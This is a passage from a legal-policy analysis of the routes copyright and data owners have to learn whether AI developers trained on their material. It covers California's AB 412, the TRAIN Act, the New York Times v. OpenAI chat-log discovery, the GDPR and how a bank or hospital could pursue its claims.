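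In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) argued that handing over so many private conversations was out of proportion to the needs of the case. But District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, rejecting both OpenAI's search proposal and its privacy argument, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

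AB 412 would have left the search to the developer, whereas here the court gave the plaintiffs the material to search themselves. But such material may not be usable as evidence. The News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations, and they quote Wang as saying the result was unusable. A hospital searching a provider's files for its own records could face the same problem if the provider first removed every date, drug and diagnosis.

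### The developers' objections

A coalition of business groups opposed AB 412 as impractical, expensive and a threat to confidential information. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of opponents also includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, three nonprofits that often oppose the expansion of copyright.

The feasibility objection is weaker for text than for other media, such as songs and images, where altered copies are harder to find. The search of OLMo 2's training data showed that an outside team can look for shared passages in a very large collection, even if the search misses paraphrases. Bauer-Kahan told a Senate committee that the committee's amendments had removed prescriptive technical language, according to a CalMatters transcript. That change would have let developers choose their own methods, but also made it harder for an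 owner to show that a search was inadequate.

The coalition argued that daily penalties could become enormous and that the burden would fall hardest on small companies. The 30-day period for fixing violations partly addressed this. The coalition also warned that anyone who comments on a web page becomes a copyright owner and could claim damages. That objection does not fit AB 412, which covered only registered works. The TRAIN Act is not limited to registered works, so a commenter could request a subpoena under it, but it creates no new right to damages.

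The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on what the developer must disclose. Listing which of one owner's works were used reveals little about the rest of a training set. But a competitor with a large catalogue could ask about hundreds of works at once and learn which collections the developer had obtained. AB 412 limited owners to one request per model every three months unless they had new information, but a single request could cover many works. Unlike the TRAIN Act, AB 412's listed provisions did not require owners to keep the answers confidential.

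Opponents also argued that the information would be useless because training is fair use. The committee replied that whether training is fair use depends on the facts, including how the developer obtained the works. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, so knowing where the files came from helped those authors more than knowing that the model had been trained on them.

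The coalition's objection that federal copyright law overrides a state bill remains unresolved. The committee thought that AB 412 did not conflict with the express wording of federal law, because it created no right to prevent training or to charge for it. But federal law already provides a subpoena in some situations, and a court might see a separate state procedure as an obstacle to it. The TRAIN Act, a federal bill, would avoid this problem.

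### Which routes work for confidential data?

| Route | What the owner has to show | What the provider has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 412 | Identity and registration numbers | A list of the owner's works it found | Dead since August 2026 |
| TRAIN Act | A sworn statement of good-faith belief | Copies or records of the owner's works | Pending until January 2027 |
| AB 2013 and the EU summary | Nothing | A general description, to the public | In force |
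| French presumption of use | Evidence that makes use likely | Evidence that it did not use the work | Passed by the Senate in April 2026 |
| US lawsuit | A plausible claim, then the evidence for it | Training data, to lawyers and experts under a protective order | Available |
| GDPR access request | A customer's identity | Whether it processes the customer's data, and any known source | Available in the EU |

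For the bank, a lawsuit is the most useful of these. It could sue the fintech company for breach of contract and use any audit rights in the licence. It has no contract with the second company, but could sue it for misuse of a trade secret if the bank had kept the records secret and had reason to think the company knew they were confidential. A US court would dismiss a claim based only on suspicion, so the bank would first need some facts, such as the result of a membership test or an email from a former employee. Under California's trade-secret law, the bank would also have to identify the secret with reasonable particularity before demanding evidence about it.

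The bank should not accept a sandbox like OpenAI's without changes. The newspapers could load their articles onto OpenAI's machines without revealing secrets, because the articles were already published. If the bank did the same with its 30,000 records, it would be putting them on a computer controlled by the company it suspects. It should ask for a protective order that covers both sides' data, and for an isolated computer controlled by a court-appointed expert. The expert would load both datasets, report the matches and erase the copies.

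The bank should also ask the court early to make the provider preserve its training files, saved models and logs. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including some after the court had ordered it to keep them. If the provider gave the court hashes of its files on the first day, the expert could later check that the files hadn't changed since then.

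US health law allows a hospital to disclose patient records in a lawsuit under a qualified protective order, which prohibits any other use and requires the recipients to return or destroy the records when the case ends. The university would still need the hospital's consent under its data-use agreement, so the hospital may be the better plaintiff. For NIH's genomic data, the Certificate of Confidentiality bars disclosure in a lawsuit unless the research participants consent.

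Many owners will be unable to afford a lawsuit. The News Plaintiffs say there were at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences before they moved for sanctions. The Times first asked for the training evidence in February 2024, and the two sides were still arguing about it in August 2026.

If the bank is in the EU, its customers have a much easier option. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a company whether it processes their personal data and where it got the data. A customer could send this request to the second company without revealing any bills or payments. If the company received the records without names, however, it could reply that it cannot tell which are hers, and she might have to supply more details to get an answer.

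A data protection authority has broader powers under Article 58. It can order a company to provide information, and it can obtain access to the company's premises and to any personal data the authority needs for an investigation. The bank could report its suspicion and let the authority compare the datasets, without giving its records to the second company. But the authority decides which cases to investigate and how thoroughly.
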